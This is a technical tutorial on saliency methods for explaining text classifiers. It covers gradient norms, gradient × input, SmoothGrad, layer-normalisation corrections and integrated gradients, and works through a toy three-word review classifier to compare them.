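# Input saliency methods for text classifiers: gradients, integrated gradients and LIME

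## Text classifiers, tokens and importance scores

Input saliency methods give each word, or piece of a word, in a text a number for how much it mattered to a classifier's prediction. A text classifier sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's learned weights which words a particular prediction depended on. Saliency methods are meant to give developers that information.

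Different methods can score the same word very differently. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four methods on one film-review sentence and one classifier, a version of the language model BERT that predicts sentiment. The method that measures the size of a gradient gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence. Gradient × input and LIME both gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier linked certain people's names to a label could not tell from these scores whether the sentence supported that suspicion.

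Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a shorter account also titled *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describe review classifiers that respond almost only to a numeric rating. These classifiers predict a positive label for a review containing "7 out of 10" even after someone rewrites the rest as a complaint. A shortcut is a rule like this one, which predicts the label in the training data but which nobody expects to hold elsewhere. Bastings and colleagues deliberately planted shortcuts in training data to see which methods would find them.

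### From a text to a probability

A network computes with numbers, so the first steps convert the text's symbols into numbers. In *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014) built a film-review classifier small enough to show each step.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the classifier reads. Here the tokens were words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 29,493 entries, and every word that occurred fewer than five times in the training set became the same "unknown" token. BERT and most later models instead split rare words into pieces, so an unusual name may become several tokens, each with its own score.

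The program then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a vector of numbers. Denil and colleagues used ten numbers per word for their best film-review model. Training adjusts these numbers together with all the other weights of the network.

The remaining layers combine the embeddings, usually with regard to their order, and end in one raw score for each class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities:

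$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{S_k}}$$

With two classes a single logit $f$ is enough, and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-f})$.

A saliency method can explain either the logit or the probability, and the two don't always change together. Suppose the logits are 2 for "negative" and 0 for "positive", which makes the probability of "negative" 0.88. If a change to the text lowers the "positive" logit to −1, that probability rises to 0.95, although the "negative" logit stays the same. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) preferred logits when generating images that maximise the score of a class. Bastings and colleagues mention an argument for using the probability instead, which is that it carries information, missing from a single logit, about how one class compares with the rest.

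### Scores, rankings and signs

An importance score is the number that a saliency method gives a token for one prediction and one class. Sorting the tokens by score produces a ranking, and for a long text a developer will mostly read the top of the ranking. Each score applies to a token at its position in a particular text, so the same word may rank first in one review and near the bottom in another.

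Some importance scores have a sign, which shows whether a feature supports the prediction or counts against it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record, where "sneeze" and "headache" support the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it. Unsigned scores give only the amount of influence, so ranking features by them puts strong evidence for a class and strong evidence against it together at the top.

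This complicates the "eastwood" example. The size of a gradient can't be negative, but gradient × input and LIME both produce signed scores, so the token they rank lowest may have counted strongly against the class rather than being irrelevant. The sign doesn't explain the whole disagreement, though, because integrated gradients also produce signed scores and rank "eastwood" in the middle.

### What a gradient is

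Three of the four methods start from a gradient. For a function of one number, the gradient is the slope, the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. The function $x^2$ has slope 6 at $x = 3$, so raising $x$ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.06. A classifier has many input numbers (ten per token in the film-review model above), and its gradient lists the slope for each one, calculated with the others held fixed. Software computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network, using the same procedure that computes weight updates during training.

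Simonyan and colleagues justify using this list by analogy with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. In a linear model, the size of a weight shows how important its input is. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it near a given input, with the gradient as the weights. The more sharply the network's output curves around that input, the smaller the region where the approximation is accurate.

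Because gradients differ from input to input, they can reveal patterns that an average over the data would hide. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) give an example in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, using measurements of 150 irises. Their classifier separated *Iris versicolor* from *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica*. It had no usable gradient, so they fitted a smooth approximation to it and took the gradient of that. The gradients indicated that *setosa* differs from *versicolor* by its smaller petals, and *virginica* by its larger ones. A single list of important features for the whole data set would have included petal size but not shown that it works in opposite directions for the two species.

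In text, each token has one slope for each number in its embedding, and a method has to reduce these slopes to one score. There are several ways to do this, and they don't produce the same ranking of tokens.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two easily confused qualities of an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans. For importance scores, this means how well they match what people consider important. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction.

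They invent a system that has some of the first quality and none of the second. It colours words by their supposed importance, choosing random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People make better decisions with the system than without it because the odd-looking highlights steer them away from wrong predictions, even though the highlights are unrelated to what the classifier computed.

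A developer looking for a fault in a classifier needs faithful explanations. If the classifier relies on the "7 out of 10" at the end of a review, a highlight on "wonderful" will look sensible but conceal the problem. Faithfulness is the harder quality to check because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly. Researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, because any explanation short of the full model loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

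Attention weights also provide one number per token, but they set how strongly one layer draws on each token's representation, whereas a saliency score relates an input token to the final output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a token can influence the output by routes other than attention, so attention weights don't capture all of its influence. Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that developers who want to know which tokens mattered should use saliency methods.

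### No half words and no absent words

Saliency methods came to text from images and tables of measurements, where inputs vary continuously. A pixel can become one per cent brighter, but no word is one per cent of the way from "slow" to "dull". The embedding space does have points between words, and the network will return a logit for any of them. But the vocabulary of Denil and colleagues occupies only 29,493 points in its ten-dimensional space, and the rest correspond to no text. A gradient describes small moves from a word's embedding to these other points. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the discreteness of language also makes it difficult to test an explanation by altering the input very slightly and seeing whether the explanation stays the same.

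A second difficulty is that measuring a word's contribution requires comparing the text with a version that lacks the word, and it isn't obvious what that version should be. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image, which is a valid input that people also regard as empty. For text, they use an embedding of all zeros, which they concede doesn't correspond to any valid input. They defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes the zero vector the limiting case of an unimportant word.

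Bastings and colleagues list other stand-ins: the average embedding, the token for unknown words, and the mask token used to hide words during BERT's pretraining. One can also delete the word, so that "not a good film" becomes "a good film". Each choice produces a different text for comparison, so the word's score can depend on which one is used.

### Origins

Baehrens and colleagues proposed the gradient of a predicted probability as an explanation of single predictions in 2009. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues used gradients to rank an image's pixels by their influence on a network's class score. In June 2014 Denil and colleagues applied the technique to text, to pick out the sentences of a film review that would make a good summary. That December, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, defined the score of a word as the dot product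 of its gradient and its embedding, later called gradient × input. In their tests, a separate, simpler classifier labelled 82.8% of reviews correctly from the top fifth of their sentences, against 83.0% from full reviews and 73.2% from a random fifth. Because a second classifier did the judging, this shows that the chosen sentences carried the sentiment, but not whether the first network had relied on them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, used the absolute size of the gradient instead and found that three different networks all gave high values to "hate" in "I hate the movie". LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, doesn't use gradients. It removes random words from the text, records the classifier's output for each altered copy and fits a simple model to the results. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated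 gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an "empty" input to the actual one.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

The methods are easiest to compare on a made-up classifier with three inputs. The text is the review "awful terrible slow", and the classifier's logit for negative sentiment is

$$f = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1) + 0.3\,x_3$$

Here $x_1$ stands for "awful", $x_2$ for "terrible" and $x_3$ for "slow". Each $x$ is 1 if its word is present and 0 if absent. For the full review $f$ is 1.3, which gives a probability of 0.79 that the review is negative. With no words, $f$ is 0 and the probability is 0.5.

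Here, a single number represents each word instead of an embedding, and zero means the word is absent. This removes one difficulty of real text, which is the lack of an agreed value for absence. The other difficulty remains in a mild form, because the formula gives a result for $x_1 = 0.5$ even though $x_1$, which represents "awful", never has that value in an actual review.

The first two words are redundant because the minimum caps their joint contribution at 1, and either word alone reaches the cap. The term for "slow" doesn't depend on the other two words. Real data contain similar overlaps. In the Wikipedia comments that Bastings and colleagues use, a comment counts as toxic if it has a single toxic phrase, so a second insult doesn't change the label. A film review's label depends on the dominant sentiment, so this hard cap is a simplification there.

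Jacovi and Goldberg observe that tests of word highlights often assume that the parts of a text contribute independently. In the made-up review, this assumption holds for "slow" but fails for "awful" and "terrible", because how much "awful" mattered depends on whether "terrible" stays in the text. The formula does not specify whether a developer should make the comparison with "terrible" or without it.

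## Gradient scores: sensitivity to small changes

Gradient scores don't require a version of the review with a word missing. Every word stays in place, the embedding of one token moves by a tiny amount, and the score records how fast the classifier's output changes. For a token $i$ whose embedding $x_i$ has $d$ numbers, the gradient of the output $f_c$ for class $c$ is a list of $d$ slopes:

$$g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c = \left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{i1}}, \ldots, \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{id}}\right)$$

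If the embedding moves by a small vector $\delta$, the output changes by about $g_i \cdot \delta$. The dot product multiplies each slope by the movement in that dimension and adds the results.

### Norms and means

Li and colleagues averaged the absolute values of each token's slopes to get one score per token. This gives the same ranking as the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, because the two differ only by the constant factor $d$, the number of slopes per token. Bastings and colleagues list two alternatives from other work: the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares, and the plain mean, which keeps the signs.

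| Slopes | Mean | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | 0 | 6 | 4.24 |
| (−3, 3) | 0 | 6 | 4.24 |
| (5, 0) | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

The output responds strongly to a token with slopes (3, −3), but the mean is zero because the slopes cancel. This token therefore ranks below one with slopes (1, 1), to which the output responds much less. Up to a constant factor, the mean is the slope in the direction that raises every number in the embedding equally, a direction with no special significance in an embedding space. When Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in training data, using the mean identified them far less often on BERT than using either norm.

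The L2 norm is the slope in the steepest direction. The L1 norm measures the largest effect when each number in the embedding can shift up or down by the same small amount. The two norms can rank tokens differently, as the table shows for (3, −3) and (5, 0).

Both norms lose the sign. The gradients (3, −3) and (−3, 3) have equal norms, even though any small movement that raises the output for one token lowers it for the other. If "slow" had a weight of −0.3 in the made-up classifier, and so counted against a negative label, its norm would still be 0.3.

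### Gradient × input

Gradient × input, the score that Denil and colleagues used to pick out sentences, keeps a sign by measuring the slope in a direction that depends on the token. It is the dot product $g_i \cdot x_i$. The reason for this formula comes from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value and slopes there:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i g_i \cdot \delta_i$$

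To shrink token $i$ to the zero vector and leave the others alone, set $\delta_i = -x_i$ and every other $\delta_j = 0$. Rearranging gives

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) \approx g_i \cdot x_i$$

The score therefore estimates how much the output would fall if a zero vector replaced the token's embedding. A positive score suggests the token supports the class, based only on the gradient at the full text.

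For a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i \cdot x_i$, the estimate is exact, because the gradient for token $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere and replacing $x_i$ with zero removes exactly $w_i \cdot x_i$ from the output. The scores also satisfy completeness, since they add up to $f(x) - b$, the difference between the outputs at $x$ and at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners already debug linear models by inspecting the products of coefficients and feature values, and they regard gradient × input as the natural counterpart for deep networks.

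In a deep network the estimate can be far off, because it extends a slope measured at one point to zero. Gradient × input satisfies completeness for linear models and for any other differentiable function where multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, such as $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ away from zero. Real classifiers rarely have this property, since most add constants at each layer. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, state that completeness holds only for linear models, which is slightly too strict.

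Gradient × input can also give a token a score of 0 because positive and negative terms cancel. A token with slopes (3, −3) and embedding (1, 1) scores 3 − 3 = 0, while one with the same slopes and embedding (1, 0) scores 3. The first token still matters, because the output changes quickly when its embedding moves in some directions, though not when it moves directly towards or away from zero.

The gradient × input score also depends on which input value is coded as zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. The networks give the same output for every image and their raw gradients are identical, but gradient × input produces different maps. The same happens in the made-up classifier if 0 stands for a word that is present and −1 for one that is absent.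 With the formula adjusted to match, "slow" still has a slope of 0.3, but its input is now 0, so its score is also 0.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, point out that gradient × input equals integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and a single step. Gradient × input therefore has a baseline, even though none appears in its formula.

### Logits and probabilities at a single point

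The gradient can start from the logit or from the probability. In a binary classifier with one logit $f$ and probability $p$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_i}\, p = p(1-p)\, \nabla_{x_i} f$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive and the same for every token in the text, so switching from logit to probability rescales all the scores equally and leaves their ranking and signs unchanged. Bastings and colleagues found no large difference between the two choices for gradient norms and gradient × input on binary classifiers, as expected from the formula.

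With several classes the common factor disappears. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of a softmax probability. In the notation used here, with logits $S_k$ and probabilities $P_k$, it is

$$\nabla_{x_i} P_c = P_c\left(\nabla_{x_i} S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla_{x_i} S_k\right)$$

The bracket contains the slope of the chosen class's logit minus the probability-weighted average slope of all the logits, so a token that raises every logit equally has no effect on that class's probability.

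Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and one number represents each token. The three logits have slopes of 1, 1 and 1 with respect to token A, and 0.4, −0.6 and 0 with respect to token B. If the score is the gradient of the first class's logit, A scores 1 and B scores 0.4, so A ranks first. If the score is the gradient of the first class's probability, it equals that probability times the difference between the first logit's slope and the probability-weighted average of the three slopes. The average is 1 for A and 0.02 for B, so A scores 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0, B scores 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.02) = 0.19, and B ranks first.

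This can also happen in a binary classifier if it ends in two logits and the developer takes the gradient of only one. The probability depends only on the difference between the logits, so the gradient of that difference ranks tokens in the same order as the gradient of the probability.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but they warn that probability gradients shrink towards zero when the classifier is very confident. At $p = 0.999$, the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001. In a binary classifier, this shrinks every token's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Lerma and Lucas also suggest the log probability as a third option. For a given input, its gradient is the probability's gradient divided by $P_c$, so the ranking is again the same.

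### Why "awful" scores zero

The review "awful terrible slow" sets all three inputs of $f = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1) + 0.3\,x_3$ to 1. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is then 2. Lowering $x_1$ to 0.99 reduces the sum to 1.99, but the minimum is still 1. The slopes for "awful" and "terrible" are therefore 0, while the slope for "slow" is 0.3. Each word's input is a single number equal to 1, so the mean, both norms and gradient × input all give the scores (0, 0, 0.3). Taking the gradient of the probability instead of $f$ multiplies these scores by about 0.17, which gives (0, 0, 0.05).

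The weakest word ranks first. The scores add up to only 0.3, although the full review's logit is 1.3, because they leave out the 1.0 that "awful" and "terrible" contribute jointly.

This is called saturation, where the output has stopped responding to features that did affect it. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate it with a function of one input, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU is a common network component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function equals $\min(x, 1)$, the cap in the made-up classifier. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but at $x = 2$ the slope is zero. Multiplying the slope by the input doesn't help, because 2 × 0 is still 0.

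"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" concludes that gradients fail a requirement called sensitivity. If an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero score. The made-up review is a less clear-cut case. Deleting either "awful" or "terrible" alone leaves the logit at 1.3, so no single word breaks the requirement. The scores become misleading only when you consider both words together.

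The effect of saturation also depends on where in the network it happens. When it comes from a very confident output probability, the gradients of all tokens shrink by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. When it happens inside the network, only the gradients of the tokens that feed into the saturated part shrink, and those tokens fall in the ranking. For example, if a review gives its rating twice and either mention is enough for the classifier, both may receive low scores even though the classifier depends on the rating.

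The usual defense of gradient scores is that they correctly measure sensitivity to small changes, even if critics want them to measure something else. While "terrible" is in the review, slightly weakening "awful" has no effect on this classifier's output. A developer who wants to know which part of a text currently affects the output, for example to find where small edits could change the prediction, has good reason to look at "slow". The scores mislead only someone who reads them as shares of the 1.3. This defense is sound for functions of continuous inputs. It is weaker for text, where even a developer interested in edits must assume that the slope indicates the effect of changing whole words. Integrated gradients deals with saturation by including slopes from before the cap takes effect.

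### Different logit gradients, identical predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, object to logit gradients for another reason. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same arbitrary function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged for every text. But it also adds that function's gradient to the gradient of each logit.

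Suppose the made-up classifier has two logits, $f$ for "negative" and 0 for "positive", and we add $2x_1$ to both. The "negative" logit becomes $f + 2x_1$ and the "positive" logit becomes $2x_1$. Their difference is still $f$, so the probabilities don't change for any review. But the gradient of the "negative" logit changes from (0, 0, 0.3) to (2, 0, 0.3), so "awful" now ranks first.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes such an alteration to VGG19, a widely used image classifier. The change strongly distorted the heatmaps based on logits but did not affect those based on probabilities. Lerma and Lucas observe that, even without tampering, two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities near an input but very different logit gradients.

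A developer can avoid the problem by taking the gradient of the probability, of its logarithm or of the difference between two logits, because a function added to every logit cancels out of all three. The problem doesn't arise in a binary classifier with a single logit, since that logit is already equivalent to the difference between two. Bastings and colleagues found close agreement between logits and probabilities in their experiments, but their formula converts a single logit into a probability, so the result is little evidence of such agreement in classifiers with many classes.

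Although logit gradients can be arbitrary, they often highlight sensible parts of an input. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logits of an ordinary trained network also describe, roughly, how typical an input is of each class. A logit gradient would then point towards more typical inputs. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks with penalties that made the logits follow the distribution of the photographs more or less closely. They then used each network's gradients to choose unimportant pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average value and measured one standard network's accuracy on the altered images. Gradients from the network with the closer match identified unimportant pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did.

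That result casts doubt on using a logit gradient to explain one particular classifier, since another network's gradients performed better. In a text classifier, the equivalent might be a word like "film", which could raise all the logits because it is typical of every kind of review. The experiments used only images, so how much this affects text is unknown. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients for interpretation.

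### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Using the probability instead of the logit as the output doesn't make gradients fully reliable. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a small, rapidly oscillating term, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the training loss. For a single correct class, this loss is minus the logarithm of that class's probability. The added term changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, but it can change the slope by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope can change by 10. They add that when a classifier is very confident, the true gradient of the loss is close to zero, so leftover noise from training can easily outweigh it.

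SmoothGrad is an attempt to average such ripples away. It adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_n), \qquad \epsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Sarpong and Commey show that the average estimates the gradient of a smoothed classifier, whose output at each point is the mean of the original outputs around it. Some versions of the method average absolute values instead, and their result does not estimate the gradient of any smoothed classifier.

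The result depends on $\sigma$, the amount of noise. With $\sigma = 0.5$ in the made-up review, $x_1 + x_2$ falls below the cap in about 8% of the noisy copies, so "awful" and "terrible" score about 0.08 each and "slow" still scores highest, at 0.3. With $\sigma = 2$, the sum falls below the cap in about 36% of copies, so the first two words score 0.36 each, more than "slow". SmoothGrad can partly undo saturation, but only with enough noise to move the input far from the actual review. Its main success, which Sarpong and Commey report for image classifiers, is a large reduction in speckle.

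### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation, a component of transformers such as BERT, interferes with gradient × input in particular. It takes a token's vector, subtracts the average of its numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a steady range as they pass through the network. Doubling the vector before this step therefore makes almost no difference to the result.

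A simplified version, which only divides a vector by its length, shows why this matters. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the classifier's output is the first of these numbers, 0.6. The gradient with respect to the original vector is (0.128, −0.096), and gradient × input is

$$3 \times 0.128 + 4 \times (-0.096) = 0$$

The output depends entirely on this vector, but the vector's gradient × input score is zero. That score measures how the output changes as the vector shrinks towards zero, and the division cancels any shrinking. The L2 norm of the gradient is 0.16, which is above zero because the output does respond to other changes in the vector.

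Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, work out the loss for layer normalisation itself. Let $R$ be the sum of gradient × input over the numbers that the layer normalises together. Then

$$R_{\text{before}} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}}{\epsilon + \text{Var}}\right) R_{\text{after}}$$

Here Var is the variance of those numbers and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only about 1/100,000 of the total remains after the step back through the layer. Ali and colleagues call this "relevance collapse". The equation describes only the total at one layer. Positive and negative scores can cancel to give a total near zero, and the rest of the network also affects the scores, so the final token scores don't all vanish.

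Attention distorts the total in a different way. An attention layer multiplies token vectors by weights that also depend on the tokens, and gradient × input gives each factor a score equal to the whole product. For example, if the output is $x_1 x_2$ and both inputs are 1, each input scores 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the output is 1.

Ali and colleagues correct both problems by treating the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants when computing the gradient. In the example above, holding the length fixed at 5 turns the output into $x_1/5$. Its gradient is (0.2, 0), and gradient × input gives 0.6, which equals the whole output. The correction takes a few extra instructions in the network's code.

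One test of the scores starts with a text made up entirely of "unknown" tokens and restores the original tokens from the highest score to the lowest. The result is the average probability of the correct class over these steps, so a higher value means that fewer top-ranked tokens were enough to predict that class. On SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, a random order reached 0.664, plain gradient × input 0.847 and the corrected version 0.908. Correcting layer normalisation alone gave 0.907, so it accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On the longer IMDB reviews, a random order reached 0.673, plain gradient × input 0.920 and the corrected version 0.939.

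Plain gradient × input therefore keeps much useful information in these transformers, and on IMDB the correction adds little. The evidence against using it to measure each input's share of the output is stronger. When Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the output, the plain sums tracked the output poorly, and in a transformer trained on handwritten digits the two were almost anticorrelated. The corrected sums matched the output much better. Bastings and colleagues found gradient × input much weaker than gradient norms on BERT, as one would expect if layer normalisation were responsible, although they did not test this.

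The corrected score can depend on how a network is implemented as well as on the function it computes. Ordinary gradients depend only on the function, so two networks that give the same output for every input also give the same gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this property essential for any saliency method. The corrected score lacks this property because it is the gradient of a different function, one that matches the classifier at this text but holds some of its internal quantities fixed.

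### Cost and access

A gradient score needs one forward pass to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the slopes. The backward pass covers every token at once, so a 500-token text doesn't need 500 runs, though each pass takes longer on a longer text. Scoring another class requires another backward pass, and SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy. The correction by Ali and colleagues adds no passes and usually makes the backward pass slightly faster, because there is less to compute.

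The developer also needs access to the network's weights, or to a service that runs the backward pass and returns the gradients. A service that returns only labels or probabilities is not enough.

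## Integrated gradients: shares of a change from a baseline

In the review "awful terrible slow", the slopes for the first two words are zero only because the logit has already reached its cap. If all three words grew together from strength 0 to strength 1, "awful" and "terrible" would raise the logit until it reached its cap, when each word was at half strength. Integrated gradients sums the slopes along this route and credits each word with the amount it changed the logit. The route starts at a baseline, an input that represents "no information", and the scores divide up the change in output between the baseline and the actual text.

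### From a path to one score per token

Let $x$ be the embeddings of the text and $x'$ those of the baseline, which has the same number of tokens. The points $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ form a straight line from the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ to the text at $\alpha = 1$. For number $j$ in the embedding of token $i$, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score

$$\text{IG}_{ij} = (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

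The integral is the average slope for that number along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the number travels.

Adding these scores across a token's embedding gives one score for the token, which is the dot product of its difference from the baseline and its average gradient. Unlike an L2 norm, the sum keeps the sign and the total. For example, if a token's embedding has two numbers with scores of 0.4 and −0.3, the token added 0.1 to the output, but the norm is 0.5.

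Software replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points on the line. In the per-token form that Bastings and colleagues use,

$$\text{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

With 100 steps, integrated gradients requires about 100 times as much computation as a single gradient, although a computer can process many of the points in parallel.

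### Completeness

The scores always add up to the output at the text minus the output at the baseline. To prove this, write the output along the line as a function of $\alpha$ alone, $h(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$. By the chain rule, its slope is

$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i \nabla_{x_i} f(x' + \alpha(x - x')) \cdot (x_i - x'_i)$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that integrating a slope gives the total change, so

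$$f(x) - f(x') = h(1) - h(0) = \int_0^1 h'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \sum_i \text{IG}_i$$

The proof requires the output to have no jumps along the line and to have a slope at almost every point. Networks built from ReLUs have kinks, and the proof still holds if the line only crosses them, but not if it runs along one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the two inputs are equal at every point and the function has no slope with respect to either.

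For the made-up classifier, the baseline is the review with no words. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line from the baseline to the full review, all three inputs equal $\alpha$ and the logit is $\min(2\alpha, 1) + 0.3\alpha$. The slopes with respect to the three inputs are (1, 1, 0.3) up to $\alpha = 0.5$ and (0, 0, 0.3) after that. Averaging them along the line gives the scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), which add up to the full 1.3 change in the logit. The gradient at the full review was (0, 0, 0.3), so switching to integrated gradients moves "slow" from first place to last.

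A score of 0.5 for "awful" is the word's share of the change in the logit when the whole input replaces the baseline. It doesn't mean that the logit would fall by 0.5 without "awful", since deleting that word alone still changes nothing.

The scores also explain only the change from the baseline. If a classifier gives the empty input a logit of 2 and the review a logit of 1.3, the scores must add up to −0.7, even though the review's logit is positive. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, observe that such a baseline is hard to find, because an object detector given an all-black image, for example, still returns bounding boxes and class scores. They use the model's output for the baseline input as the zero point.

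### How many steps are enough

Completeness provides a test of the approximation. The scores should sum to the classifier's output on the text minus its output on the baseline, and any difference from that total is an error. In the made-up review, the error shrinks as follows.

| Steps $m$ | "awful" | "terrible" | "slow" | Sum | Gap to 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
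| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.3 | 1.26 | 0.04 |
| 101 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.3 | 1.29 | 0.01 |

With one step, the scores are the same as for gradient × input. With five steps, two of the five points lie below the cap, where the slope is 1, so the score for "awful" is two fifths of its change from the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise increasing $m$ if the error is larger. For a translation network, whose output curved more sharply, they used 100 to 1,000 steps.

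A large gap proves that the scores are wrong, but the gap can also be small when the scores are wrong, because their errors can cancel. If one token's score is 0.2 too high and another's is 0.2 too low, the sum is still correct. The test also can't detect a badly chosen baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

### Logits and probabilities along a path

For a binary classifier, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times $p(1-p)$. This factor doesn't affect the ranking at a single point, but it changes with $p$ along a path. It is largest at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so integrated gradients of the probability gives more weight to the part of the path where $p$ is near 0.5.

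Integrating the probability's gradients instead of the logit's can reverse a ranking. Suppose the weight of "slow" in the made-up classifier is 0.55 instead of 0.3. Integrating the logit's gradients gives "awful", "terrible" and "slow" scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0.55), so "slow" ranks first. Integrating the probability's gradients gives about (0.110, 0.110, 0.104), so "slow" ranks last. "Awful" and "terrible" raise the logit only in the first half of the path, as the probability climbs from 0.50 to 0.78. "Slow" makes half of its contribution to the logit in the second half, when the same rise in the logit increases the probability less.

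Both sets of scores are complete, but the first adds up to the change in the logit, 1.55, and the second to the change in the probability, 0.325. A developer has to decide which change to explain. In experiments by Bastings and colleagues, integrated gradients was the only gradient-based method for which this choice made a large difference.

### The axioms and the claim of uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues derived their method from requirements, or axioms, because they distrusted experiments. If altering the pixels that a method ranks highest barely changes the output, the method may be wrong, or the model may behave oddly on altered images that resemble nothing in its training data. Every experimental test they considered mixed up such causes. They proposed instead that a saliency method should have these properties:

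| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the text and the baseline differ in one input and the outputs differ, that input gets a non-zero score. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. |
| Dummy | An input that the function doesn't depend on gets a score of zero. |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores. |
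| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. |
| Symmetry | Two inputs that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in both text and baseline, get equal scores. |

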